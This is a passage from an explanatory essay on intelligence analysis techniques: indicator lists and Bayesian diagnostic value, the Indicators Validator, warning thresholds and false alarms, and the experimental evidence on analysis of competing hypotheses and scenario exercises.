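An indicator should change an analyst's mind more when it has a higher diagnostic value. This value is how much more likely the observation is under one scenario than under the alternatives. Suppose the office gives the monarchy a 5 per cent chance of falling, and fuel protests appear in 80 per cent of kingdoms that are about to fall and 40 per cent of those that are not. The office now sees fuel protests.

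Out of 1,000 kingdoms like this one, 50 are about to fall, and 40 of those have protests. The other 950 are safe, but 380 of them also have protests. So 40 of the 420 kingdoms with protests will fall, or about 9.5 per cent. The protests have nearly doubled the risk, but the monarchy will very probably survive.

This is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a scenario S after an observation E:

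P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) ÷ [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not S) × P(not S)]

The vertical bar means "given". The rule is easier to use with odds, because the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods. A probability of 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19. The protests are twice as likely if the monarchy is about to fall as if it is not, so the odds become 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2 in 21.

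A rarer sign, such as guard officers moving their families abroad, might appear in 30 per cent of kingdoms about to fall and in 3 per cent of the others. The ratio is 10, so the odds rise to 10 to 19 and the probability to about 34 per cent. This is much stronger evidence, but the office will usually not see it, because 70 per cent of kingdoms about to fall don't show the sign.

The office also learns something when a sign does not appear. Without the fuel protests, the probability falls from 5 per cent to about 1.7 per cent, because most kingdoms about to fall would have had them. If the officers' families stay at home, it falls only to about 3.7 per cent. An office therefore needs some common signs as well as rare ones, because the absence of rare signs is not very reassuring.

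### Several signs with one cause

Five signs that each double the odds of a scenario are strong evidence if they are independent, meaning that once it is known whether the scenario holds, seeing one sign makes the others neither more nor less likely. In that case, the five signs together raise the odds from 1:19 to 32:19, and the probability from 5 per cent to about 63 per cent.

But suppose the five signs are fuel protests, late wages, rising prices, money leaving the country and cuts in subsidies. A fall in the oil price could produce all of them. If it always produces all five together, an analyst who has seen one learns nothing from the other four, and the probability stays at about 9.5 per cent. If the signs come from two separate causes, the odds double twice and the probability is about 17 per cent.

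In the Zambria table, food and energy shortages, inflation and unpopular economic policies have separate rows, and all of them darken in 1985. A reader may mistake one economic crisis for several separate failures. Pherson Associates tell analysts to ask whether the indicators in a set are redundant. The simplest way to answer is to write a cause beside each indicator and count the distinct causes.

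### The Indicators Validator and its critics

The same firm sells a procedure for removing weak indicators, the Indicators Validator. Analysts list mutually exclusive scenarios across the top of a table and the indicators down the side. They then rate how likely each indicator is to appear in each scenario, on a five-step scale from highly likely to highly unlikely. Next they re-sort the rows to put the indicators that best separate the scenarios first, and remove indicators with few "unlikely" or "highly unlikely" ratings, because these fit several scenarios. Finally, they check that each scenario still has enough indicators and track the ones that remain.

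The firm's example has four scenarios for attacks by the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba: an attack on the Taj Hotel with small arms and grenades, simultaneous small-arms attacks on several targets, simultaneous suicide bombings, and simultaneous attacks with hostage-taking. One indicator is highly likely before suicide bombings and highly unlikely before the other three, so it is worth keeping. Another is highly likely in three of the four scenarios, so it gives analysts little help in telling which attack to expect.

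These scenarios are not mutually exclusive. In November 2008 the group's gunmen attacked several places in Mumbai at once, including the Taj, with rifles and grenades, and took hostages. The attack fitted three of the four columns. An indicator of all three would have given excellent warning of the attack, but the procedure rates such an indicator lower because it does not distinguish between the scenarios.

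Timms, Mandel and Nelson (2020) make the more basic criticism that the Validator is based on how likely each indicator is in each scenario but leaves out base rates, meaning how probable each scenario was to begin with. They add that its results can conflict with standard measures of how much information an observation provides.

An invented case shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the kingdom has a 60 per cent chance of staying as it is, a 35 per cent chance of peaceful reform and a 5 per cent chance of revolution. One indicator, secret weapons purchases, has a 90 per cent chance of appearing before a revolution and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. Another, new arrests of moderate critics, has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if the kingdom stays as it is or before a revolution, but a 10 per cent chance before reform. The Validator rates the weapons purchases higher because they point to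 a single scenario.

An analyst who had to name the most likely future would learn more from the arrests than from the weapons purchases. With no indicator, the best guess is that nothing will change, which is right 60 per cent of the time. The weapons purchases never alter that guess, because no change remains more likely than revolution even when they appear. With the arrests as the indicator, the best guess is still no change if they appear, but it becomes reform if they don't, and an analyst who follows this rule is right about 86 per cent of the time. Information theory measures the average reduction in uncertainty in bits, where one bit is what a person learns from a fair coin toss. The arrests provide about 0.49 bits and the weapons purchases about 0.12.

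The Validator is still defensible in this case for an office whose job is to warn of revolution, since that office has less need to distinguish reform from no change. For that office, the weapons purchases are the better indicator because they raise the probability of revolution from 5 to 32 per cent, while the arrests raise it only to about 7 per cent. The best indicator depends on the decision it is meant to inform, so the Validator suits offices concerned with one feared outcome but is less suitable as a general test of indicators.

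Two other weaknesses are harder to defend. The verbal ratings hide differences that matter a great deal for rare events, since an analyst could call an appearance rate of either 10 per cent or 1 per cent "highly unlikely". If weapons purchases appear in 10 per cent of kingdoms that are not heading for revolution, they raise the probability of revolution to 32 per cent, but if the rate is 1 per cent, they raise it to 83. Analysts using the Validator might also discard modest indicators such as the fuel protests, because they are common in both futures. Yet five such indicators with separate causes would together raise the risk from 5 per cent to 63. Adding two rows of numbers to the table, one for the probability of each scenario and one for the rates behind the words, would fix most of these problems, though the tool would lose some of the simplicity that the firm advertises.

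### False alarms and thresholds

An office watching its indicators must eventually decide whether to warn anyone. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) applies signal detection theory, which grew out of the wartime problem of spotting aircraft on radar, to intelligence. An analyst can make two kinds of error: a miss, when something happens without a warning, and a false alarm, when a warning comes and nothing happens. The hit rate is the share of real events that the analyst warns of, and the false alarm rate is the share of uneventful cases in which the analyst warns anyway.

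When an event is rare, even a very good test produces more false alarms than hits. In McClelland's example, a company tests 1,000 employees for drugs, 20 of whom are users. The test catches 95 per cent of users and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It flags 19 users and 49 innocent people, so a positive result is right only 28 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to coups and terrorist attacks, which are much rarer than drug use.

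The office can choose how much evidence it needs before it warns. Suppose it watches five independent indicators like the fuel protests, and the initial risk is again 5 per cent. Each indicator has an 80 per cent chance of appearing if the monarchy is about to fall and a 40 per cent chance if it is not.

| The office warns if it sees | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Chance that a warning is right |
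|---|---|---|---|
| At least three signs | 94% | 32% | 14% |
| At least four signs | 74% | 9% | 31% |
| All five signs | 33% | 1% | 63% |

An office that waits for all five signs will rarely raise a false alarm, but it will miss two falls out of three. McClelland recommends d′, which measures analysts' skill separately from their caution. It is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, after both are converted to standard scores using a bell curve. In all three rows d′ is about 2, so the analysts are equally skilled in each. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better indicators can reduce both.

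The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed fall would do compared with a false alarm. If it would do nine times as much, the office should warn whenever the probability is above 10 per cent. The fuel protests alone put the probability at 9.5 per cent, just below the threshold, and a second independent sign would raise it enough to justify a warning. The ratio is a policy judgment, so the people who receive the warnings should help to set it.

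Repeated monitoring also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an office runs its test every quarter, with an independent 9 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, it has an 84 per cent chance of at least one in five years of calm. In practice, results from different quarters are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but an office that watches for long enough should expect some false alarms and tell its readers so in advance.

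Analysts seldom set thresholds this deliberately, and McClelland suspects that a publicised error shifts them. In May 1987 the crew of the American frigate *Stark* tracked an Iraqi jet but did not judge it hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months later the crew of the *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. McClelland sees a similar pattern in the failure to prevent the attacks of September 2001 and the false alarm over Iraq's weapons. Experiments show that people change their thresholds when the consequences of missed threats and false alarms change. The historical pairs are weaker evidence, since the errors involved different people and had other causes.

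A threshold written down in advance is harder to change after a scare. Pherson Associates plot a country's foreign currency reserves from late 1992 to early 1995 with a fixed line at the warning level, so anyone can see when the reserves cross it. To justify the line, analysts must still know how often reserves fell that low in other countries without a crisis.

Nobody has such figures for most indicators, so the percentages would be guesses. Offices could improve them by comparing past estimates with what happened. McClelland cites Dutch weather forecasters who gave probabilities for a year and then learned that their figures were too high. By the end of the following year, their accuracy had improved markedly. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but an analyst of monarchies may wait years, so an office would have to pool results from many countries to learn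 much.

### Outdated lists and targets who learn

An indicator list reflects what its writers believed when they wrote it. Those beliefs may have been wrong, or the issue may have changed since. Pherson Associates warn that a narrow or outdated list can reinforce analysts' biases, encourage them to discard new evidence and falsely reassure their readers. If the kingdom's opposition now organises by phone, a list based on the size of crowds outside mosques will show calm while a revolt takes shape. The office would then be worse off than with no list, because it would have reassuring scores to cite.

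The firm's remedy is periodic review. Analysts can use the key assumptions check for this, since every indicator rests on a premise about how the scenario would unfold, and they can challenge those premises one by one. But an analyst who replaces indicators whenever they point to trouble, arguing that they no longer mean what they used to, will never have to issue a warning. It is safer to record the reason for each change and keep scoring the old indicator alongside the new one for a while.

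People under observation may also find out what the observers are looking for. If drug makers learn that the police watch for bulk purchases of acetone, they can buy it in small amounts from many shops. An indicator that once appeared in 30 per cent of real cases and 3 per cent of innocent ones may then appear in 3 per cent of both. Neither its presence nor its absence would then change the odds, but an analyst using the old figures would still be somewhat reassured by its absence. Targets can also stage a sign to provoke false alarms, until the office raises its threshold or its readers start to ignore its warnings.

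Some signs are harder to hide than others. A drug laboratory has to vent its fumes, and an army preparing to invade has to move fuel and ammunition to the border. An intelligence office that expects its targets to learn what it watches for should therefore prefer signs of activities the targets can't avoid, even if other signs are easier to collect.

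## The psychological case for and against the techniques

Psychologists and intelligence officers disagree about whether structured techniques improve analysts' judgment. Former officers, above all Heuer and Pherson, developed many of the techniques and defend them. The critics are mostly psychologists who study judgment and forecasting, some at Canada's defence research agency. Both sides accept that analysts are prone to bias.

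### Face validity

Heuer and Pherson argue that there is a rational reason to expect a technique to help if it is designed to offset a weakness in human thinking that research has shown. They call this face validity in the passages that Sheen reproduces. Their example is working memory, which holds only a few things at once, so people handle a complex problem better in small pieces. A table of indicators separates the two dozen signs of trouble that nobody could weigh together in their head.

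What-if analysis has a similar justification, because people tend to think an event is unlikely if they have never pictured it. So does the key assumptions check, because people rarely question a premise that nobody has stated.

Defenders of the techniques want to keep intuition, since most intelligence is not numerical and somebody has to interpret it. Artner and colleagues cite a 2009 article by Sundri Khalsa, a Marine Corps intelligence expert, who argued that people do better when they combine intuition with a systematic process. Khalsa drew on studies from medicine, oil exploration and other fields, but few of the studies dealt with intelligence analysis.

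A method can have face validity and still not work. In the blog post *the odni rating scale issues abound* (2019), Tim van Gelder explains the difference using a scale for grading intelligence reports. The scale has face validity because it seems, roughly, to be about the right thing, but it is valid only if the scores reflect what the graders meant to measure. Likewise, the test of a technique meant to improve judgment is whether judgment improves.

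Voice stress analysis, whose promoters believed a machine could detect lies from tiny tremors in the speaker's voice, is a cautionary example. According to a National Academies workshop summary, researchers who examined two dozen studies from a 30-year period found that the machines did about as well as a coin toss. The theory about tremors was also false. Structured techniques have a firmer basis, because people really do anchor on early figures and favour evidence for what they believe, but this doesn't show that listing assumptions stops people from doing either.

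### Reasoning that others can check

Another defence, which depends less on psychology, is that the techniques make an expert's assumptions easier to challenge. An expert who says only that the king will survive gives colleagues little to dispute except the expert's reputation. But if the expert writes down that the forecast depends on the guard's obedience, a colleague who knows the guard can object. Heuer and Pherson report that analysts value this highly because it brings out differences of opinion early.

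Kristian Gustafson, who teaches intelligence studies at Brunel University, develops the argument in an essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish research institute. He calls the techniques thinking tools and considers them worthwhile even if they improve accuracy only modestly. A commander who can see the assumptions and gaps behind an assessment can decide how far to rely on it. The agency can also use the record later. If the monarchy falls, reviewers with a list of premises can find out which one failed, not just that the forecast was wrong.

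This is probably the defenders' best argument, since it would hold even if the techniques made no difference to average accuracy. But it assumes that the written reasoning is the real reasoning, and an analyst who has already decided can fill in a table to match. The critics add that a completed table looks objective although every entry is a subjective judgment, so it may give analysts and readers more confidence than they should have. They think the techniques move intuition into the individual steps rather than remove it. For example, an analyst explaining the king's fall still judges by feel whether soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd.

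### Biases come in opposed pairs

The critics' first objection is that most biases have an opposite. If the right probability is 80 per cent, an overconfident analyst might say 95 and an underconfident one 65. Agencies warn analysts about overconfidence but say little about underconfidence, which researchers found when they scored Canadian strategic forecasts. Analysts who heed the warning may tone down all their judgments, including those that were already too cautious, and their readers then learn less than the agency knows. Warnings about confirmation bias could similarly lead analysts to second-guess sound conclusions indefinitely.

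The critics make this point about the techniques in general. Applying it to what-if analysis is an inference, but a fairly direct one, because analysts using that technique argue only for the event that their office doubts. They may be reassured if every pathway they find is far-fetched, but the procedure has no step for drawing that conclusion. If the exercise changes their estimates of the event's likelihood at all, it will usually raise them.

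Suppose the monarchy's true chance of falling is 10 per cent, and a what-if exercise raises everyone's estimate by five points. The exercise corrects an office that started at 5 per cent, but it doubles the error of one that started at 15. Both offices could have described the fall as "very unlikely" under Directive 203, and both would have seemed good candidates for the exercise, so an office can't tell from its own confidence whether it is overconfident.

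One remedy would be for the analysts, after explaining how the monarchy fell, to put equal effort into explaining how it survived the king's death, a collapse in oil revenue or a lost war. This would take twice as long and might simply leave them with two vivid stories, but they would not have practised arguing for only one outcome.

The key assumptions check seems to have a milder form of the same problem. In the CIA's version, analysts challenge every premise, which is more likely to reduce their confidence in the analytic line than to increase it. The later version by Beebe and Pherson is more balanced because a group can also mark an assumption as supported. Indicators can avoid favouring either outcome if analysts count the signs that fail to appear as well as those that do. An analyst who lists only signs of revolution, and notices only the ones that appear, will drift towards predicting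 a revolution.

Missing a revolution does more harm than a false alarm, which is a good reason for an office to lower its threshold for warning, but not to raise its estimate of the probability. If the analysts inflate their estimate and the minister, knowing the stakes, also acts on small risks, they count the same harm twice. The critics complain that agencies avoid this issue by trying to reduce bias without deciding how much of the opposite error they would accept in exchange.

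### Noise at each step

The critics' second objection is that agencies have neglected noise, which is unsystematic variation between judgments of the same evidence. Two analysts may read the same reports and reach different probabilities, or the same analyst may judge them differently on different days. The critics argue that the techniques may increase noise, because each step requires a subjective judgment and later steps build on the result.

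Their main example is analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. The usual instructions do not define "consistent", so one analyst may take it to mean how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, and another how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence. The two probabilities can be very different. For the fuel protests in the imaginary kingdom, they were 80 per cent and about 9.5 per cent, so the first analyst would rate the protests as highly consistent with a coming fall, and the second would not.

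Whether extra steps add noise depends on how analysts combine them. When they multiply the probabilities in a pathway, the errors compound. Take the four steps by which quarrelling princes bring down the monarchy, and suppose analysts' estimates of each step typically vary by about a fifth in either direction, so that most put a 50 per cent step between 40 and 60. If their errors on the steps are independent, the relative spread grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it doubles over four. For a pathway with a central estimate of 6 per cent, about two thirds of the analysts would give a figure between 4 and 9.

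Averaging reduces noise. If four analysts made these estimates separately and the office averaged their answers, about two thirds of such averages would fall between 5 and 8 per cent. Even a spread of 4 to 9 per cent would be an improvement if analysts who judged the whole pathway at once gave figures from 2 to 20 per cent. Which method is noisier cannot be determined from theory alone. The critics' objection is therefore a good reason to measure noise, but it does not show that structured techniques make it worse.

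The critics' argument needs some adapting for what-if exercises, which usually produce a story rather than a number. One team may write about quarrelling princes and another about bread riots. This variation is useful if the office pools the stories into a longer list of pathways, but it is a problem if the office runs the exercise once and watches only for that team's story. The same applies to the key assumptions check, where two teams may list different premises, so an office could have them work separately and compare the lists. Written definitions of each indicator score should reduce the noise in scoring.

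Defenders might reply that the techniques are meant for groups, whose members can correct one another. But a group that settles on one answer through discussion may only have hidden the variation, since another group with the same reports could have reached a different answer.

### Heuer's appeal to common sense

The critics' third objection is that agencies adopted the techniques because they seemed good, without requiring evidence that they worked. Influential insiders proposed them, the most powerful agency endorsed them, and others followed so as not to fall behind. After the Iraq failure, agencies could also point to training in the techniques as proof that they were making analysis more rigorous. The critics say an idea's appeal is weak evidence for it, because most ideas that seem good fail when scientists test them.

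In a talk at the National Academy of Sciences in December 2009, Heuer said that he would love to see the techniques tested, and that agencies had so far tested them only by using them, which was not adequate. But he thought tests of accuracy would be difficult and unlikely to change much, partly because analysts trust their own experience more than research. *Heuer* (2010), a blog post by a teacher of analysts at Mercyhurst, a college in Pennsylvania, summarises the talk. Its author disagreed that tests would change little, and expected analysts to change their behaviour readily if shown a method that improved their "batting average" in real conditions.

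Heuer went further in an August 2010 email, after members of an association of intelligence teachers suggested testing analysis of competing hypotheses. He asked whether they really needed an experiment to show that analysts do better when they start with several hypotheses instead of one and look for evidence against them. He also doubted that a good experiment was feasible. If a test did not replicate exactly how agencies use the technique, or should use it, he would be "inclined to ignore it and stick with my common sense judgment".

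He had a point about realism. Heuer and Pherson's book lists conditions that can change the result of an experiment, including the purpose of the technique, the procedure, the participants' skill and whether they work alone or in groups. Heuer thought, for example, that analysis of competing hypotheses reduces confirmation bias largely because analysts must draw up a full set of hypotheses before weighing any of them. An experimenter who gives participants the hypotheses will not measure that benefit.

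But Heuer asked for more than realism. A defender of the techniques who accepts his condition can reject one test because it differs from agency practice, and another because agency practice differs from the manual. The condition would also undermine his own case, because much of his evidence that analysts are biased came from experiments on people outside intelligence, in settings quite unlike an agency. If those findings apply to analysts, experiments on the remedies should be considered too.

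The critics accuse Heuer of a double standard, since he taught analysts to distrust conclusions that merely feel right. They also argue that research costs little compared with intelligence failures, since reducing the chance of a trillion-dollar mistake by one in ten thousand would be worth $100 million. The Mercyhurst teacher proposed that colleges first test many methods and agencies then try the most promising ones, which would largely meet Heuer's concern about realism.

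The book is more favorable to testing than the email. Heuer and Pherson write that the Indicators Validator, Pherson's tool for removing weak indicators, should ideally be tested before agencies encourage all analysts to use it. They suggest applying it to the indicator lists in existing reports and counting how many indicators have little diagnostic value. This test wouldn't be very demanding, because it would use the Validator itself to identify the weak indicators. A better test would compare how often the original and shortened lists gave correct warnings and false alarms.

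### Whether accuracy is the right standard

The two sides also disagree about what a test should measure. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes three standards agencies have used: whether a report follows the rules of tradecraft, whether its forecasts come true, and whether it affects a decision. Every year, ODNI's graders score a sample of reports against the tradecraft standards in Directive 203, but they leave out the one on accuracy because it is so hard to judge.

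Riehle illustrates the difficulty with a 1951 review by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee of 36 of its own assessments of communist intentions. The committee classed 25 as correct, three as incorrect and eight as not yet proved incorrect. It admitted that it had sometimes worded its judgments equivocally enough to leave a wide margin of error. It had also completely missed the Berlin blockade and North Korea's invasion of the South, and a tally of published forecasts does not count such omissions.

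Probabilities make scoring harder still, as Heuer pointed out in his 2009 talk. If an analyst gives an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, the analyst may still have been right. Researchers can get around this by scoring many forecasts together, since about 70 out of 100 such events should happen. But to tell reliably whether events that analysts rate at 5 per cent really happen 10 per cent of the time, they would need nearly 200 forecasts with known outcomes. An agency would probably need several years to collect that many for coups.

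The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* that people predicted less accurately after working through scenarios. Heuer and Pherson's other reply, which Sheen reproduces, is that accuracy is the wrong test because intelligence agencies do not use scenarios for prediction. Artner and colleagues compare intelligence work on this view to that of football scouts, who help a coach beat the other team and do not predict who will win. They also describe a National Intelligence Council what-if paper that explored how a damaging event could happen but gave no likelihood, which the method allows. Some scenario specialists oppose giving probabilities at all, because readers may then ignore the less likely futures.

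This reply is partly right, because a scenario can be useful even if it never happens. But a minister who reads a paper on how the national guard might seize the capital has to decide whether to bring embassy staff home, and that depends on how likely the seizure is. If the paper gives no probability, the minister will have to guess, perhaps from how vivid the story was. The paper can therefore make the minister's judgment worse even if its writers predicted nothing. Scouts also have to choose which of the other team's plays are worth preparing for.

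Defenders also claim that the techniques improve accuracy. Heuer and Pherson say that they can reduce the frequency and severity of error. In his essay for Centrum Balticum, Gustafson says that they reduce the risk of catastrophic misjudgment, and suggests that rigorous use of them may explain why American and British analysts foresaw Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 when their French and German counterparts did not. Such claims need evidence about analysts' errors, and the Ukraine comparison is weak evidence because the services may also have had different information.

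The reply about prediction changes what researchers should measure. Heuer and Pherson say that a what-if exercise prepares analysts to recognise early signs of change. Researchers could give two groups the same stream of reports, have only one group do the exercise first, and compare how soon each group notices a real change and how many false alarms it raises. They could also check whether the analysts' pathways included what later happened, and whether an assumptions check had listed the premise that failed. They would need to account for the length of the lists, because a team that lists fifty pathways is more likely to include the right one but gives readers less idea what to prepare for.

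Analysts can use scenarios and forecasts together. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes adding probability forecasts to scenario planning, red team analysis and other structured techniques. An office that did this could tell the minister how the guard might seize the capital and how likely it thinks a seizure is. Researchers could later score the forecast.

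## What controlled experiments have found

No published experiment appears to have tested what-if analysis, a key assumptions check or an indicator list on its own. In 2016, Artner and colleagues still listed controlled experiments as future work, and most tests of structured techniques since then have dealt with analysis of competing hypotheses. The evidence on what-if analysis is therefore indirect. The most similar techniques are scenario exercises and pre-mortems, in which people also imagine a future and explain how it came about.

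In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly assign people to use a technique or not, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the technique. Experiments vary widely in what they measure. Some compare people's probability estimates with a correct answer or with later events, while others ask how confident people feel or count the reasons they come up with. Success on one measure is weak evidence of success on another, because a team that lists more ways for a king to fall may be no better at judging whether he will.

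### Analysis of competing hypotheses

In this technique's table, analysts usually rate evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent with a hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent). They add up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis and favour the one whose total is closest to zero.

The early results were mixed. Artner and colleagues cite two controlled experiments that Folker ran in 2000 with analysts at the US military's regional intelligence centres. Structured hypothesis testing made the analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment but not in the other. In a 2004 study, published in a journal in 2008, researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, found that the technique reduced confirmation bias in people with no intelligence background but had no effect on professional analysts. The professionals may already have been doing what the technique prescribes, or the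 study may have been too small to detect a benefit. The MITRE team measured bias rather than accuracy, and analysts who weigh evidence more fairly can still reach the wrong answer.

In 2018, some of the critics published a more informative test with 50 British intelligence analysts who had signed up for a training course and had been in the job for 14 months on average. A randomly chosen half took the lesson on analysis of competing hypotheses before the task and had to use the technique. The other half did the task however they liked and took the lesson afterwards.

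The task was set in an imaginary region with four tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. The analysts had to give the probability that a detainee belonged to each tribe. For each tribe, they knew how common 12 traits were, such as using social media or wearing traditional clothes. They also knew which of these traits the detainee had. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of about 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent.

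Analysts who used the technique missed these figures by 26 percentage points on average, and the others missed by 21. Random guesses would have missed by 33. The gap between the groups could be due to chance. With only 25 people in each, the results are consistent with anything from a two-point benefit to an eleven-point harm. A study would need about 85 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of the observed size. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the technique makes analysts less accurate, but a large improvement on this kind of task looks very unlikely.

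The technique did help analysts judge how useful each trait was for identifying the tribe. The researchers compared the analysts' ratings of usefulness with a mathematical measure of it. The correlation was 0.68 for analysts who had used the technique and 0.17 for the others, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is probably the best experimental evidence that bears on indicator lists. Rating one trait against every tribe is much like rating one indicator against every scenario, so filling in a table row by row may help analysts see which indicators help to tell the scenarios apart. In the experiment, however, better ratings did not lead to better probability estimates.

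The scoring rule may explain why. Suppose four reports fit hypothesis A very well and a fifth counts strongly against it. Under the technique, analysts ignore the four reports in A's favour, so A scores −2. The same four reports are neutral for hypothesis B and the fifth counts slightly against it, so B scores −1 and ranks first. But if each of the first four reports is twice as likely under A as under B, and the fifth is four times as likely under B, the evidence as a whole favours A by 4 to 1. The technique also has no step for base rates, which in the tribe problem were 5 per cent for one tribe and 45 per cent for another.

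In 2019 some of the same researchers reported on the written work of 50 analysts, half of whom had used the technique. Those trained in it had not followed all its steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. The design and the number of analysts match those of the tribe experiment, so counting the two articles as independent evidence would be a mistake.

Heuer would have objected that the tribe problem is nothing like intelligence work. The analysts received exact percentages, an assurance that the detainee was telling the truth and a complete list of hypotheses, so they skipped the step of drawing up hypotheses, from which Heuer expected much of the benefit. The researchers replied that they saw no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a harder one. This reply is only partly convincing, because a coarse scale from −2 to 2 discards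 a lot of information when the analyst has exact percentages, but less when the evidence consists of a few ambiguous reports. Still, anyone who claims that the technique works better on messy problems needs an experiment to show it.

Two researchers reviewed the whole literature in 2024 and found seven articles describing six experiments on the technique. They concluded that it has little or no overall benefit for judgment and may even do harm, although some parts of it might help. They advised agencies not to require training in it or its use. One of the two had helped run several of the experiments, but their conclusion still fits the results better than that of a different reviewer, who called the technique effective in 2017. The 2017 review relied on small studies that mostly didn't measure accuracy, including the MITRE study, which had a null result for professionals.

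The verdict on analysis of competing hypotheses applies only partly to other techniques. What-if analysis has no table or rule for adding up ratings, so the flaws in the scoring rule don't count against it. But the experiments do undermine a more general defence of structured techniques. The researchers who ran the tribe experiment had often heard trainers say that a technique might not always help but at least could not hurt. Analysis of competing hypotheses has about as much face validity as any technique in the primer, and its record in experiments shows that face validity is little reassurance.

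### Brainstorming and devil's advocacy

Reviewers disagree about two other techniques, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. A German psychologist who reviewed the research in 2023 found support for both. Other researchers have found that brainstorming groups underperform and that appointed critics achieve little. Most of the disagreement arises because the experimenters compared different things.

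*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) cites a 1991 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many experiments and found that groups produce fewer unique ideas than individuals do when brainstorming. The fair comparison is between five people in a room and five people working separately, with duplicates removed from their combined list. A manager who replaces a single analyst with a group of five will get more ideas, but the same five people would usually have produced even more by writing their ideas down alone first. One reason is that only one member of a group can speak at a time, and the others lose ideas while they wait.

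Groups can avoid much of this loss by exchanging ideas in writing, and later research on such variants of brainstorming partly explains the favourable review. Each participant in a what-if exercise should therefore write down pathways to the event before anyone discusses them. However, the brainstorming experiments mostly counted ideas and did not measure whether the group then judged a question more accurately.

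Experiments on devil's advocacy also differ in what they compare. The favourable review draws partly on studies of how well people predict and how fully groups share what their members know, and in these, having an appointed critic often works better than having none. But Artner and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers that compared an appointed critic with someone who really disagreed. The real dissenter stimulated better thinking, which suggests that a devil's advocate doesn't necessarily make people re-examine their views. Both findings can be true, because an appointed critic can be better than no critic and still worse than a real dissenter. If an office already has an analyst who believes the king will fall, it should let that analyst make the case, and assign the role only if nobody holds the view.

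What-if analysis also gives the analyst a role of this kind. It may let a junior analyst safely describe the king's fall, but colleagues can also safely treat the description as a game.

### Scenario exercises and inflated probabilities

Scenario consultants, who help companies imagine several different futures, promise that people will become less overconfident if they picture reasons they might be wrong, according to the economics website Econlib (2006). Philip Tetlock tested this claim on political experts. He asked them to imagine a range of futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy, and compared the probabilities they gave before and after.

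The exercise made the experts' probabilities less coherent. When outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility, their probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, but after the exercise the totals were well above that. Each future seemed more likely once the experts had pictured it in detail, and they did not lower the probabilities of the others to compensate. The effect was stronger among experts who thought flexibly and drew on many ideas, although they otherwise forecast best in Tetlock's research. Presumably they found unfamiliar futures easier to imagine, which made those futures seem more likely to them.

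The experts' predictions also became less accurate in both experiments. This result is less secure than the one about coherence, because it depends on what happened to two countries, whereas probabilities that add up to well over 100 per cent are a mistake whatever happens. Canada stayed together, so anything that raised the experts' estimate of a break-up was bound to hurt their scores. But Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in 1995, and if slightly more of them had voted yes, the exercise might have looked like good preparation.

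Other experiments show that people can make this mistake without any story. People give an outcome a higher total probability when somebody splits it into parts, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. In two experiments, the separate probabilities that undergraduates gave for a terrorist attack by Al Qaeda and an attack by anyone else added up to 2.4 times the probability they gave for an attack by anyone. Similarly, the British analysts in the tribe experiment gave probabilities for the four tribes that added up to 177 per cent if they had used analysis of competing hypotheses and 154 per cent if they had not. When the same analysts judged only whether the detainee came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two figures added up to almost exactly 100 per cent.

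The inflation in Tetlock's experiments may therefore have come partly from the number of outcomes the experts imagined and partly from the detail in which they imagined them. In what-if analysis, the analyst also looks for several pathways and describes each one in detail.

The effect is a particular problem for the method of adding up pathways. In the example of the oil kingdom, three pathways with probabilities of 6, 6 and 4 per cent gave the monarchy a 16 per cent chance of falling. If the team spends a week on the three stories and comes to believe that each has a 10 per cent chance, the total rises to 30 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about the kingdom. If then asked how likely the monarchy is to survive, the team may still answer 85 per cent, so that the two estimates add up to 115 per cent.

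An office can easily notice the excess total and correct it by dividing both figures by 1.15, which gives 26 per cent for the fall and 74 per cent for survival. These figures add up to 100 per cent, but 26 per cent is still much higher than the 16 per cent that the team believed before it wrote the stories. An office should therefore also have analysts record an estimate before the exercise and explain any change afterwards. A change is easy to justify if the team discovered a pathway it had overlooked, but suspect if it only described the old pathways at greater length.

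These experiments are the strongest reason to worry about what-if analysis. Tetlock asked his experts for probabilities, so he could catch the inflation by adding them up. What-if papers often give no probabilities, so nobody can check them this way.

### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

A later experiment had a more encouraging result. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments that one group, which included Tetlock, ran among its own forecasters.

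In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. They also varied whether people worked alone, alone but able to see how others were forecasting, or in teams. Each of the nine combinations had about 177 people. The volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree, but they were not intelligence analysts. They answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012, and could update their forecasts until a question closed. The researchers scored the 85 questions that closed that year.

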